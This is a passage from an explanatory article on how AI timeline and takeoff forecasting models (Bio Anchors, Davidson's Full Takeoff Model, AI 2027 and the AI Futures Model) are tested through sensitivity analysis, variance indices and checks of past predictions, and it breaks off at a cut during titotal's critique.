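# Testing AI takeoff models: sensitivity analysis and the checking of past predictions

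## Takeoff and timeline models and the two ways of testing them

Forecasters use mathematical models to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of capability (a timeline) and how long it will take to go from one high level of capability to a much higher one (a takeoff). The best-known models date from 2020 onwards. Their central dates range from the late 2020s to the 2050s, partly because they forecast different milestones and make different assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development.

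How far to trust a takeoff or timeline forecast depends on which assumptions produce it and how accurate earlier predictions were. Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions matter by measuring how a model's output changes when its inputs or equations change. Retrospective validation compares a model's earlier predictions with later measurements.

### What the forecasts claim

One example of a timeline claim comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, gave even odds that an Automated Coder would exist by November 2027. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows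 it.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy makes a takeoff claim. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority.

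Takeoff lengths from different forecasts may not be comparable, because the forecasts can measure between different milestones. Davidson starts counting when AI can do 20% of tasks. The AI Futures Project usually counts from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, which it defines as AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An early date for advanced AI also does not necessarily imply a fast takeoff. The two go together in Davidson's model, because if AI is easier to build, less progress is needed to complete the takeoff. Kokotajlo has doubts about this link. He has suggested that if the key milestones come late, huge stocks of computing power will have built up by then and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

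Forecasters rarely give a single date. They give a probability distribution and report a few points on it. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The 10th percentile is the date with a 10% chance, the 90th percentile the date with a 90% chance. These are the August 2026 forecasts of Lifland and colleagues for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
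|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts differ by five months at the early end and by forty years at the late end, which their medians alone don't show.

The most likely single year (the mode) can also differ from the median. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts a takeoff in 2027. That was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile-fast scenario, meaning that he expected events to go slower about four times in five. If events run somewhat behind the scenario, that therefore does not prove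 that the probabilities behind it were bad.

### Inputs, equations and outputs

A model's inputs are numbers that the forecaster measures or guesses, such as the growth rate of computing power. Its equations turn these inputs into a path of AI progress over time. The output is a date, a duration, or a probability distribution over either.

A small model from Lifland and colleagues has all of this in three numbers. It concerns uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. At a coding uplift of 2, programmers write code twice as fast as they would without AI. At 1 the AI makes no difference, so the quantity of interest is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's inputs were:

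- a present coding uplift of 2;
- a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1;
- an uplift of 20 at the point where the Automated Coder arrives.

The equation is plain exponential growth. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, the doublings take about 21 months, so starting from August 2026 gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's published median is earlier and comes from a fuller model, in which the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding.

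Even the present uplift is hard to estimate. A study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR suspected that this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4. Kokotajlo weighed these and other estimates and settled on 2.

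The larger models have effective compute underneath. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training an AI. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute combines them: it is the compute used in training, multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with the software of 2025 might be worth ten with the software of 2020. For the largest training run in the world, he writes:

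effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add, so Davidson could treat a takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. His best guess for the distance was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude, so the 10,000-fold increase (four orders of magnitude) would take eight years. When he included AI that automates part of the research and modeled investment more carefully, the same best guess gave five years. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. The median was about three years, with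 a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5.

A forecaster also needs some measure that ties effective compute to what AI can do. One such measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, so an AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. METR measures this on well-defined tasks that a computer can grade, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work.

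Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. Lifland and colleagues treat the index as a rescaled logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 they set the index's current level at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

Forecasters often adjust a model's output by hand before they publish. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder when run with Lifland's inputs. He moved the date to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found and for possible shortages of training data. The 2030 date is therefore the one to use in testing the model, because the 2032 date also reflects Lifland's judgment.

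### The models that recur

Ajeya Cotra wrote **Bio Anchors** (2020) while at Open Philanthropy to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Her model combines the growth of spending, the price of compute, algorithmic progress, and several guesses, called "anchors", at the compute that training would require. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, some anchors start from the human brain, and one counts all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. The model gives a probability of transformative AI for each year, with a median of about 2050.

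**The Full Takeoff Model (2023).** Davidson kept Cotra's approach to training requirements and added the effect of AI on AI research. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a core of three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute and the share of tasks that AI has automated. Davidson's report gives a median of 2043 for AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a professional) and about three years for the takeoff. The online description gives 2045 and 3.6 years.

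Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI's effects on the whole economy as a loop in which investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Users set many inputs, including the difficulty of full automation and the returns to research, and the model projects economic growth, investment and automation over time. Epoch AI warns that these projections are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and that the numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

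**The AI 2027 timelines model (April 2025).** The AI Futures Project built this model to accompany the AI 2027 scenario. In its simpler version, the main inputs are METR's time horizon, the rate at which it grows, the horizon that a "superhuman coder" would need, and how much AI speeds up research along the way. A superhuman coder is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. It matches a company with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as the company's best one and working 30 times as fast. With median inputs, the model gave a date of 2027 or 2028 for this milestone. A separate model covered the takeoff.

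**The AI Futures Model (December 2025).** This successor model combines timelines and takeoff in one set of equations. The inputs to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) include the growth of compute and of the human workforce, the time-horizon trend, and the rate at which AI gains "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model predicts dates for a series of milestones from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. With Lifland's inputs, getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence took less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. The fastest runs usually need a feedback loop in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before.

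The five models are not independent of one another, because Davidson and Epoch AI took their estimate of training requirements from Cotra's method, and all five treat algorithmic progress as a multiplier on compute or something close to it. If that treatment is wrong, the error could affect all five.

### Why each test needs the other

The three-number uplift model is small enough to do a sensitivity analysis by hand. Cutting the doubling time from 5 months to 4 moves the Automated Coder's arrival from May 2028 to January 2028. Raising only the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, delays it to September 2028. Lowering only the present uplift from 2 to 1.2, the top of METR's measured range, delays it to May 2029. Over these ranges the present uplift matters most, so a better measurement of it would be more useful than a long debate over the threshold.

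Sensitivity analysis can be done without waiting for events, but it can't show whether the present uplift is 2 or 1.2, or whether uplift grows exponentially at all. Answering those questions requires measurement. The model implies that a coding uplift of 2 in August 2026 becomes 3 in January 2027, so a measurement of 2.1 in January would count against it.

A forecast can change little under every variation its authors try and still be wrong. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of the Automated Coder from the time-horizon trend, from uplift and from the revenue of AI companies. The three methods gave similar dates, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness, though they admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. Less than three months later METR reported that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice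 its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated that this meant AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the most aggressive of the August distributions had given a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November.

METR's figure is an estimate, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic withheld the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported. The figure may turn out to be too high, but the forecasters accepted it and looked for the fault in their model. Their three methods had all fed into the same equations for how AI speeds up research, so agreement between the methods could not have exposed a fault in those equations.

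Conversely, a forecast can come out right because its errors cancel. Suppose the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028, as the small model predicts from an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months. An uplift of 1.5 and a doubling time of about 4 months would give the same date. If those were the true values, someone who checked only the final date would carry two wrong numbers into the next forecast, where the errors might not cancel. A check in January 2027 would tell the two pairs apart, since the first implies an uplift of 3 by then and the second about 2.2.

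An average can hide large misses on individual predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall, but Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level.

The date in Bio Anchors was wrong because of its estimate of algorithmic progress, the input to which Cotra had given the least time. Critics focused on the strange anchors, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest offset each other, and keeping only the most plausible ones barely changes the result. Cotra had discussed which inputs mattered and let readers change them, but she used single values rather than ranges for some of the central ones. A formal sensitivity analysis might well have identified algorithmic progress as the input to check, though only later measurements showed that her value was too low.

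## Varying the inputs to see what drives the forecast

Dividing a distance by a speed, as Davidson did for the takeoff, also gives the simplest compute-based timeline. The distance runs from the effective compute of today's largest training run to the effective compute that a milestone requires. The speed is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Since growth multiplies, both go into the formula as logarithms:

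years to target = log(required compute / present compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

Take present compute as 10²⁷ FLOP. If the milestone requires 10³⁶ FLOP, effective compute has to grow a billionfold, and at 2.5 times a year that takes 22.6 years. Someone who expects AI sooner could dispute either the growth rate or the requirement. These are the waits in years under two values of each:

| Yearly growth | Requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement 2 × 10³² FLOP |
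|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 22.6 | 13.3 |
| 12 times | 8.3 | 4.9 |

Faster growth alone brings the milestone forward by 14.3 years, and the lower requirement alone brings it forward by 9.3. Changing both inputs brings it forward by 17.7 years. This is less than the sum of the two separate effects, 23.6 years, which would put the milestone a year in the past.

The savings can't simply be added together, because the time each change saves depends on the other input. The lower requirement reduces the growth needed in effective compute by 3.7 orders of magnitude. That much growth takes 9.3 years at 2.5-fold growth per year and 3.4 years at 12-fold.

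The 17.7 years therefore can't be divided between the two inputs in a unique way. If a forecaster changes growth first, growth accounts for 14.3 years and the requirement for 3.4. If the forecaster changes the requirement first, the requirement accounts for 9.3 years and growth for 8.4, which reverses the ranking. Ratios avoid this problem here, since faster growth always divides the wait by 2.7 and the lower requirement always divides it by 1.7. This works only because the formula is a simple quotient, unlike models in which AI feeds back into AI research.

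### One input at a time

In a one-at-a-time test, the analyst starts from a baseline run, moves one input across its plausible range, records how far the output moves, and resets the input before testing the next. A tornado chart shows the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. The table below gives the numbers for two such charts, one starting from the slowest combination of growth and requirement and the other from the fastest. It adds a third input, present compute, which could be about three times lower or higher than 10²⁷ FLOP.

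| Input varied | Range | Years, from the slow baseline | Years, from the fast baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 2.5 to 12 times | 8.3 to 22.6 | 4.9 to 13.3 |
| Requirement | 2 × 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP | 13.3 to 22.6 | 4.9 to 8.3 |
| Present compute | 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 21.4 to 23.9 | 4.5 to 5.4 |

Present compute has the smallest effect on the forecast from either baseline, so a better count of today's compute would improve the forecast little. The order of the bars is more reliable than their lengths. The bar for the requirement is nearly three times as long in one chart as in the other, and a reader who sees only one chart can't know that.

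With many inputs, a one-at-a-time test also leaves most combinations untried. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and Paola Annoni showed this geometrically in 2010. The possible combinations can be represented as a box with one dimension per input and the baseline at its centre. Every run of a one-at-a-time test lies inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With two inputs, the ball is a circle in a square and fills 79% of it. With eight inputs it fills 1.6%, and with 33, the number in the AI Futures Model, about two parts in 10¹⁶. Very early and very late dates come from the corners of the box, which the ball doesn't reach and where several inputs are extreme together.

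In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2019), Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from many fields and found that 42% failed to explore the range of inputs properly. They also complained that researchers confuse uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, with sensitivity analysis, which finds out where the uncertainty comes from. A forecast that reports only a wide range of dates is an uncertainty analysis.

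### Sampling every input together

A Monte Carlo simulation does reach the corners, because every run draws all the inputs at random. Sorting the results gives the percentiles.

The method gives a median wait of 9.7 years when applied to the simple formula, with growth ranging from 2.5 to 12 times and the requirement from 2 × 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP (both spread evenly on a logarithmic scale). The 10th percentile is 6.6 years and the 90th is 15.6. The extremes of 4.9 and 22.6 years are rare because they require both inputs to be at the ends of their ranges.

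The percentiles depend on the input distributions, which for AI forecasts are mostly judgment. Thomas Kwa's small timelines model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight inputs. Kwa drew them from triangular distributions, in which probability rises linearly to a peak and then falls linearly. He took the ranges from other forecasting models and from asking around, and called them educated guesses. The median date for automating 99% of AI research was mid-2032. Kwa told readers not to rely heavily on the exact date, since he hadn't thought hard about the exact input values.

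A Monte Carlo run doesn't by itself show which inputs matter. To find out, Kwa fixed one input at a series of values while continuing to sample the other seven, and plotted the median date at each value. Two inputs moved the date most:

- **The difficulty exponent, β.** It measures how quickly further improvements in software become harder to find. Kwa's range was 0.3 to 1, and even at 0.9 the median date was only 2034.
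- **The slowness of automation, 1/v.** It measures how much more efficient AI must become before it can take over more of the research. The median date reached 2036 only when this input exceeded 3.6, at which point going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold gain in efficiency.

The other six had modest effects. The share of research that depends on labour rather than compute matters little because both grow fast in the model, labour through automation and compute through investment, so progress is quick whichever counts for more.

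This is better than a one-at-a-time test because each point on the curve averages over many settings of the other inputs. It can still miss the effects of combinations. Kwa concluded that dates after 2036 would need both a high β and slow automation, which two separate curves can't show.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure separate and joint effects on one scale. Call the model's output Y and its inputs X₁, X₂ and so on. The first-order index of an input is

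Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To compute the index for input i, the analyst fixes that input at some value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and repeats this across the range of input i. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the output. It is the share of the total variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of input i alone.

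The total index is

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ stands for every input except i. Here the analyst fixes all the others, measures how much the output still varies, and averages over the settings of the others. The total index includes everything the input does in combination with other inputs. If it is close to zero, the forecaster can set the input to any value in its range and forget about it. A first-order index of zero doesn't permit this, since an input may delay the date under some settings and advance it under others, so that the averages stay flat.

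For the simple formula with the ranges above, the indices come out exactly:

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Requirement | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The two first-order indices sum to 0.98, and the remaining 0.02 is the joint effect. The joint effect is small because most sampled combinations lie near the middle of the range, where the two effects are almost additive. The separate savings added up to 5.9 years more than the combined saving because that comparison used opposite corners of the range.

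The indices depend on the input ranges as much as on the model. Suppose better data narrowed growth to between 2.5 and 3.5 times a year and left the requirement as uncertain as before. The requirement's first-order index would rise from 0.20 to 0.73, and growth's would fall to 0.27. A forecaster who is overconfident about an input, and so gives it too narrow a range, will therefore underestimate how much it matters.

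The number of model runs required is a further obstacle. The standard method for estimating both indices takes N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is the base sample size, often a thousand or more. With N at 1,000, that is 10,000 runs for Kwa's eight inputs and 35,000 for the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model.

### Inputs that move together

All of this assumes that inputs vary independently, but often they don't. If AI turns out to need less compute than expected, investors may invest more, and a low compute requirement would then coincide with fast growth.

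Correlation between inputs can change the spread of a forecast even when the range of each input stays the same. If the lowest requirement in the simple formula were always paired with the fastest growth, and the highest with the slowest, the wait would range from 4.9 to 22.6 years. If the pairing were reversed, it would range only from 8.3 to 13.3 years. A simulation that draws the two inputs independently produces a spread between these two cases.

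Correlation also makes the Sobol indices harder to interpret. Learning the growth rate would now reveal something about the requirement, so both indices include some of the same variance and the first-order indices can sum to more than 1. An input with no effect of its own can even have a high index because it is correlated with an input that does have an effect.

Kwa sampled his inputs independently, except for a few that he calculated from the same quantities. The AI Futures Project instead specified correlations between inputs, so in simulations where AI gets better at coding quickly, it also tends to get better at research taste quickly (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). That seems reasonable, since similar training might improve both, but the strength of the correlation is another guess, and varying one input at a time would not reveal its effect.

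### What moves the Full Takeoff Model

Epoch AI coded Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and published several analyses of it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lists a Monte Carlo run of 10,000 samples, a second run with a more aggressive distribution for the training requirement, a comparison of scenarios, and a parameter importance analysis. Epoch AI calls the importance analysis superficial and gives the Monte Carlo run more weight.

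The AGI dates quoted for this model come from different settings. According to the AI Futures Project, the model gave 2040 with Davidson's own choice of inputs. Davidson's written report has a median of 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045, which is the median of a Monte Carlo analysis that counts only the runs in which AGI arrives before 2100. The median over all the runs would be later, because the excluded runs are the slowest. A run at best-guess inputs can also differ from the median or the average of many runs. In the simple formula, the middle values of the two inputs give 9.7 years, but the average over all the samples is 10.5, because slow growth adds more years than fast growth saves.

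Davidson's analysis centres on two inputs. One is the compute needed to train AGI, for which his best guess is 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. The other is the ratio between that and the compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, which he puts at 10,000.

The training requirement affects the speed of takeoff as well as the date. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* compares the two Monte Carlo runs using AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy completes a four-year doubling before it begins a one-year doubling. An alternative version uses eight and two years instead.

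| Median training requirement | Slow takeoff, 4-year then 1-year doubling | Slow takeoff, 8-year then 2-year doubling |
|---|---|---|
| about 10³¹ FLOP | 49% | 32% |
| about 10³⁶ FLOP | 74% | 47% |

Shifting this one distribution by five orders of magnitude raises the probability of a slow takeoff from about 50% to 75%. These figures concern the economy, which can lag behind what AI can do, so they don't convert directly into the number of years AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%.

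**The gap** mainly affects the length of the takeoff. Davidson's first rough calculation gave 8 years at his best guess, but it gives 2 years with a gap of 10 and 16 years with a gap of 100 million. No other input in that calculation has as wide a range.

A smaller gap makes takeoff faster, but it also delays AGI if the training requirement is held fixed. The *Takeoff speeds report* attributes the delay to earlier systems doing less to accelerate development. A small gap puts the AI that can do 20% of tasks close to AGI in difficulty, so that AI arrives late and has little time to speed up development. The ranking of inputs therefore depends on which output the analyst looks at.

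The training requirement and the gap interact strongly. If the training requirement falls from 10³⁶ to 10³² FLOP and the gap closes entirely, so that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs as much compute as AGI, the takeoff shrinks to a little over nine months. But AGI comes only slightly more than a year earlier, even though training it takes 10,000 times less compute. Much of the benefit of the lower requirement disappears because fewer useful systems come before AGI and investment rises later. In the model, investors "wake up" once AI can automate 6% of tasks, and with no gap this happens about three years later than before.

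Changing an input can also alter something the analyst meant to hold fixed. The model's code derives the requirement for every level of automation from the requirement for AGI and the gap. If an analyst thinks the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder than Davidson assumed, but wants to leave the 20% level where it was, they would naturally raise the AGI requirement to 10³⁹ and the gap to 10 million. The code then lowers the requirement for 5% automation by a factor of about 12, and investors wake up about two and a half years sooner. This earlier wake-up comes from how the code spaces out the tasks, but someone reading only the names of the inputs would attribute it to the economics of AI.

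Davidson used an informal sensitivity argument to decide what to leave out of his model. He considered letting each automated task make neighbouring tasks easier to automate, which he thought would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs somewhat less likely. He decided against it because the estimates of training requirements were so rough that the refinement would make little difference. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it assumes that the training requirements are the larger source of error. An analysis that included the refinement could have tested that assumption.

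### What moves the AI Futures Model

Different inputs determine the date of the Automated Coder and the length of the takeoff, so the AI Futures Project has to treat the two separately in its sensitivity analysis.

Three inputs matter most for the date, and all concern METR's time horizon:

- how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before (if doublings get easier, growth is superexponential);
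- how long a doubling takes at present;
- how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs.

METR points out that varying only how much easier the doublings get can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The required horizon is nearly as uncertain. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo wonders whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, so reaching it would take about ten more doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that would add nearly three and a half years.

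Kwa considers it a defect for a forecast to depend this heavily on the time horizon. He thinks the horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate precisely how its growth will change, and that direct estimates of uplift would give narrower ranges. His own model leaves the time horizon out and starts from the rate at which software is getting more efficient. Its forecast is steadier, but partly because of the ranges he chose for the replacement inputs, which are also guesses. Existing estimates of uplift also disagree widely, and leaving out the time horizon reduces the real uncertainty only if the inputs that replace it are better measured.

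For the takeoff, the most important input is how fast AI gains research taste as effective compute grows. Several others can stretch the takeoff beyond six and a half years when set unfavourably:

- how much better the best human researchers are than typical ones;
- how much research slows down when it has a tenth of the compute for experiments;
- how good the Automated Coder's research taste already is when it arrives;
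- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour, where the forecasters' 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times the present speed.

These inputs are harder to estimate than those behind the date. METR's chart at least shows a trend, but nobody has a long series of measurements of AI research taste. So Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on timelines. He also expects that, for now, disputes over how to model takeoff will matter more than evidence on the value of any one input.

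The time-horizon inputs also affect how long the takeoff lasts, but mostly indirectly, by changing when it starts. Takeoff lasts 2.7 years if doublings get 10% easier each time, and over four years if they stay equally hard. A second test suggests that the takeoff is longer mainly because it starts later, when compute is growing more slowly. If doublings get only 1% easier, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Returning that input to 10% and lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months gives December 2039 and February 2044. Both takeoffs last four years and two months. Matching the start dates in this way separates an input's own effect from the effect of delay, whereas a tornado chart would combine them.

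### When progress feeds on itself

The speed of takeoff in the AI Futures Model depends most on the balance between two opposing effects. As AI becomes more capable, its research taste improves, which makes each experiment more productive. But the best ideas get used up, so each further gain takes more research.

Write S for software efficiency. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how quickly ideas become harder to find, as in Kwa's model. To isolate the feedback, hold compute and coding fixed and let AI do all the research. Research effort then rises in proportion to S^m, while the effort needed for a given rate of growth rises in proportion to S^β. Dividing one by the other gives

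growth rate of S = constant × S^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, software's growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If m equals β, growth is exponential. If m is less than β, each doubling takes longer than the last unless compute or another outside input speeds up progress. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity because better taste alone can produce it.

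The threshold's effect on the forecast depends on how much progress is still needed to reach it. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes one year and that each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the previous one's time.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 17 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
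| 1.05 | 13 | 121 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 7,344 |

Multiples of 0.95 and 1.05 lead to fairly similar waits over ten doublings, but over forty, the wait at 1.05 is seven times as long as at 0.95. At 0.7, the last thirty of the forty doublings together take about a month. A small difference in m or β near the threshold can therefore determine whether a takeoff finishes within a few years or, left to itself, practically never finishes.

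*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports this multiple for doublings of research uplift. With Lifland's median inputs, the multiple is 1.2, so there is no taste-only singularity. In the simplified equation above, β then exceeds m by about a quarter. But 38% of his simulations fall below 1, and 17% fall below 0.7, the value used in the AI 2027 takeoff model.

A median describes such a mixture badly. Suppose takeoff lasted 2 years in every accelerating run and 20 years in every other run. If 38% of runs accelerated, the median would be 20 years and the average about 13, though no run would last close to 13 years. If new evidence raised the accelerating share to 51%, the median would drop to 2 years. Variance would barely change, with the standard deviation rising only from 8.7 to 9.0 years. Sobol indices have the same problem because they divide up variance. They are also hard to apply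 when some runs never reach superintelligence, because those runs have no duration and the analyst has to make up a cut-off.

The real simulations split less cleanly. The AI Futures Model lets compute keep growing during the takeoff, which keeps many runs from stalling when their feedback is too weak to accelerate. With Lifland's inputs, the median run takes about five years. The forecasters describe the model as less "binary" than the one for AI 2027, which held compute fixed and gave more probability to very fast and very slow takeoffs. Growing compute puts more runs between the two groups, but the fastest runs still usually need feedback strong enough to accelerate.

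An analyst can give more information by reporting the chance that progress accelerates, and then the range of takeoff lengths with and without acceleration. The analyst can also sort the runs by outcome and compare their inputs, a method called Monte Carlo filtering. The AI Futures Project did something similar and found that 35% of the simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027 had stronger feedback than the AI 2027 model, compared with 17% of all simulations. Early arrival and strong feedback go together partly because some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after that milestone, and partly because of correlations that the forecasters put in.

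Forecasters disagree about which side of the threshold is more likely. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, compares the rate at which AI software has been improving with the growth in research effort needed to sustain it, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. Software progress probably comes out ahead, which favours acceleration. A simulation in the companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, holds compute constant, so no outside growth reduces the difference between outcomes on either side of the threshold.

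The AI Futures Project instead estimates the strength of the feedback from research taste, based on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various past measures. Its condition is stricter because it excludes any help from better coding, which may explain part of the difference. Both estimates rest on proxies, and Lifland's median case would cross the threshold if β fell by only about a fifth relative to m.

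## Changing the equations instead of the inputs

Varying the inputs can't reveal a mistake in the equations that connect them. Doubt about which equations are right is called structural uncertainty, and an analyst can measure it by keeping the inputs fixed and changing the equations. In the AI 2027 timelines model, replacing one growth curve for METR's time horizon with another moves the forecast by about three years.

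### A curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date

The AI 2027 model starts in early 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. If growth is exponential, every doubling takes 4.5 months. In the model's superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6.

Write d for the length of the first doubling. The first n doublings then take

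d + 0.9d + 0.9²d + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹d = 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total time approaches 10d without passing it, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10d. If d is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. After that the equation stops making sense, and for 2030 it gives a number with an imaginary part.

This limit depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shrink, not on the starting horizon or the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the limit would be 20d, or 90 months.

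The next table shows how long the horizon takes to reach ten working years (20,000 hours), which was Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder. The calculation leaves out any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential, months | Superexponential, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 100 | 41 |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 145 | 43 |
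| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

The starting horizon and the required horizon both matter much less on the superexponential curve than on the exponential one. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the superhuman coder by more than 13 years on the exponential curve and by eight months on the superexponential one. Raising the required horizon from ten years to 100 adds 15 months on the exponential curve and a little over two months on the superexponential one.

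A tornado chart of the superexponential version would therefore have short bars for both horizons, but only because of the choice of curve. An analyst who overlooked this might conclude that the horizons don't need to be measured more carefully.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. Titotal worked out the curve's equation from the forecasters' written description and released code, plotted it with their median inputs, and ran it backwards to compare it with the past.

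titotal's main finding was the fixed date. The forecasters had spread their bets, giving the superexponential curve 45% of the simulations, the exponential curve another 45%, and a slowing curve the remaining 10%. A Reddit user had re-run this whole mixture from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date stayed in the 2020s, and the median moved only to 2035. The superexponential runs had hardly moved at all.

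Every superexponential run used the same 10% rate of shrinkage, so the Monte Carlo simulation left out one of the largest sources of uncertainty. The simulation also used a single value for the present horizon, but that made little difference on the superexponential curve.

The model contains a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research as a whole. It starts at about 1.1 in 2025 and rises as AI gets closer to the superhuman coder. When the model was run backwards, the multiplier fell to about 0.6 in 2022, a strange result because it would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that the tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

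The multiplier applied to all the curves, so even the "exponential" one accelerated in calendar time, and the superexponential one accelerated for two reasons. With median inputs, the superexponential curve missed METR's past measurements by more than the exponential one did. titotal also fitted a different accelerating curve. It matched the data about as well as a superexponential one but gave a horizon of only a few months in 2030, so a good fit alone could not justify the forecasters' choice of curve.

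titotal found the forecasters' reasons for superexponential growth weak:

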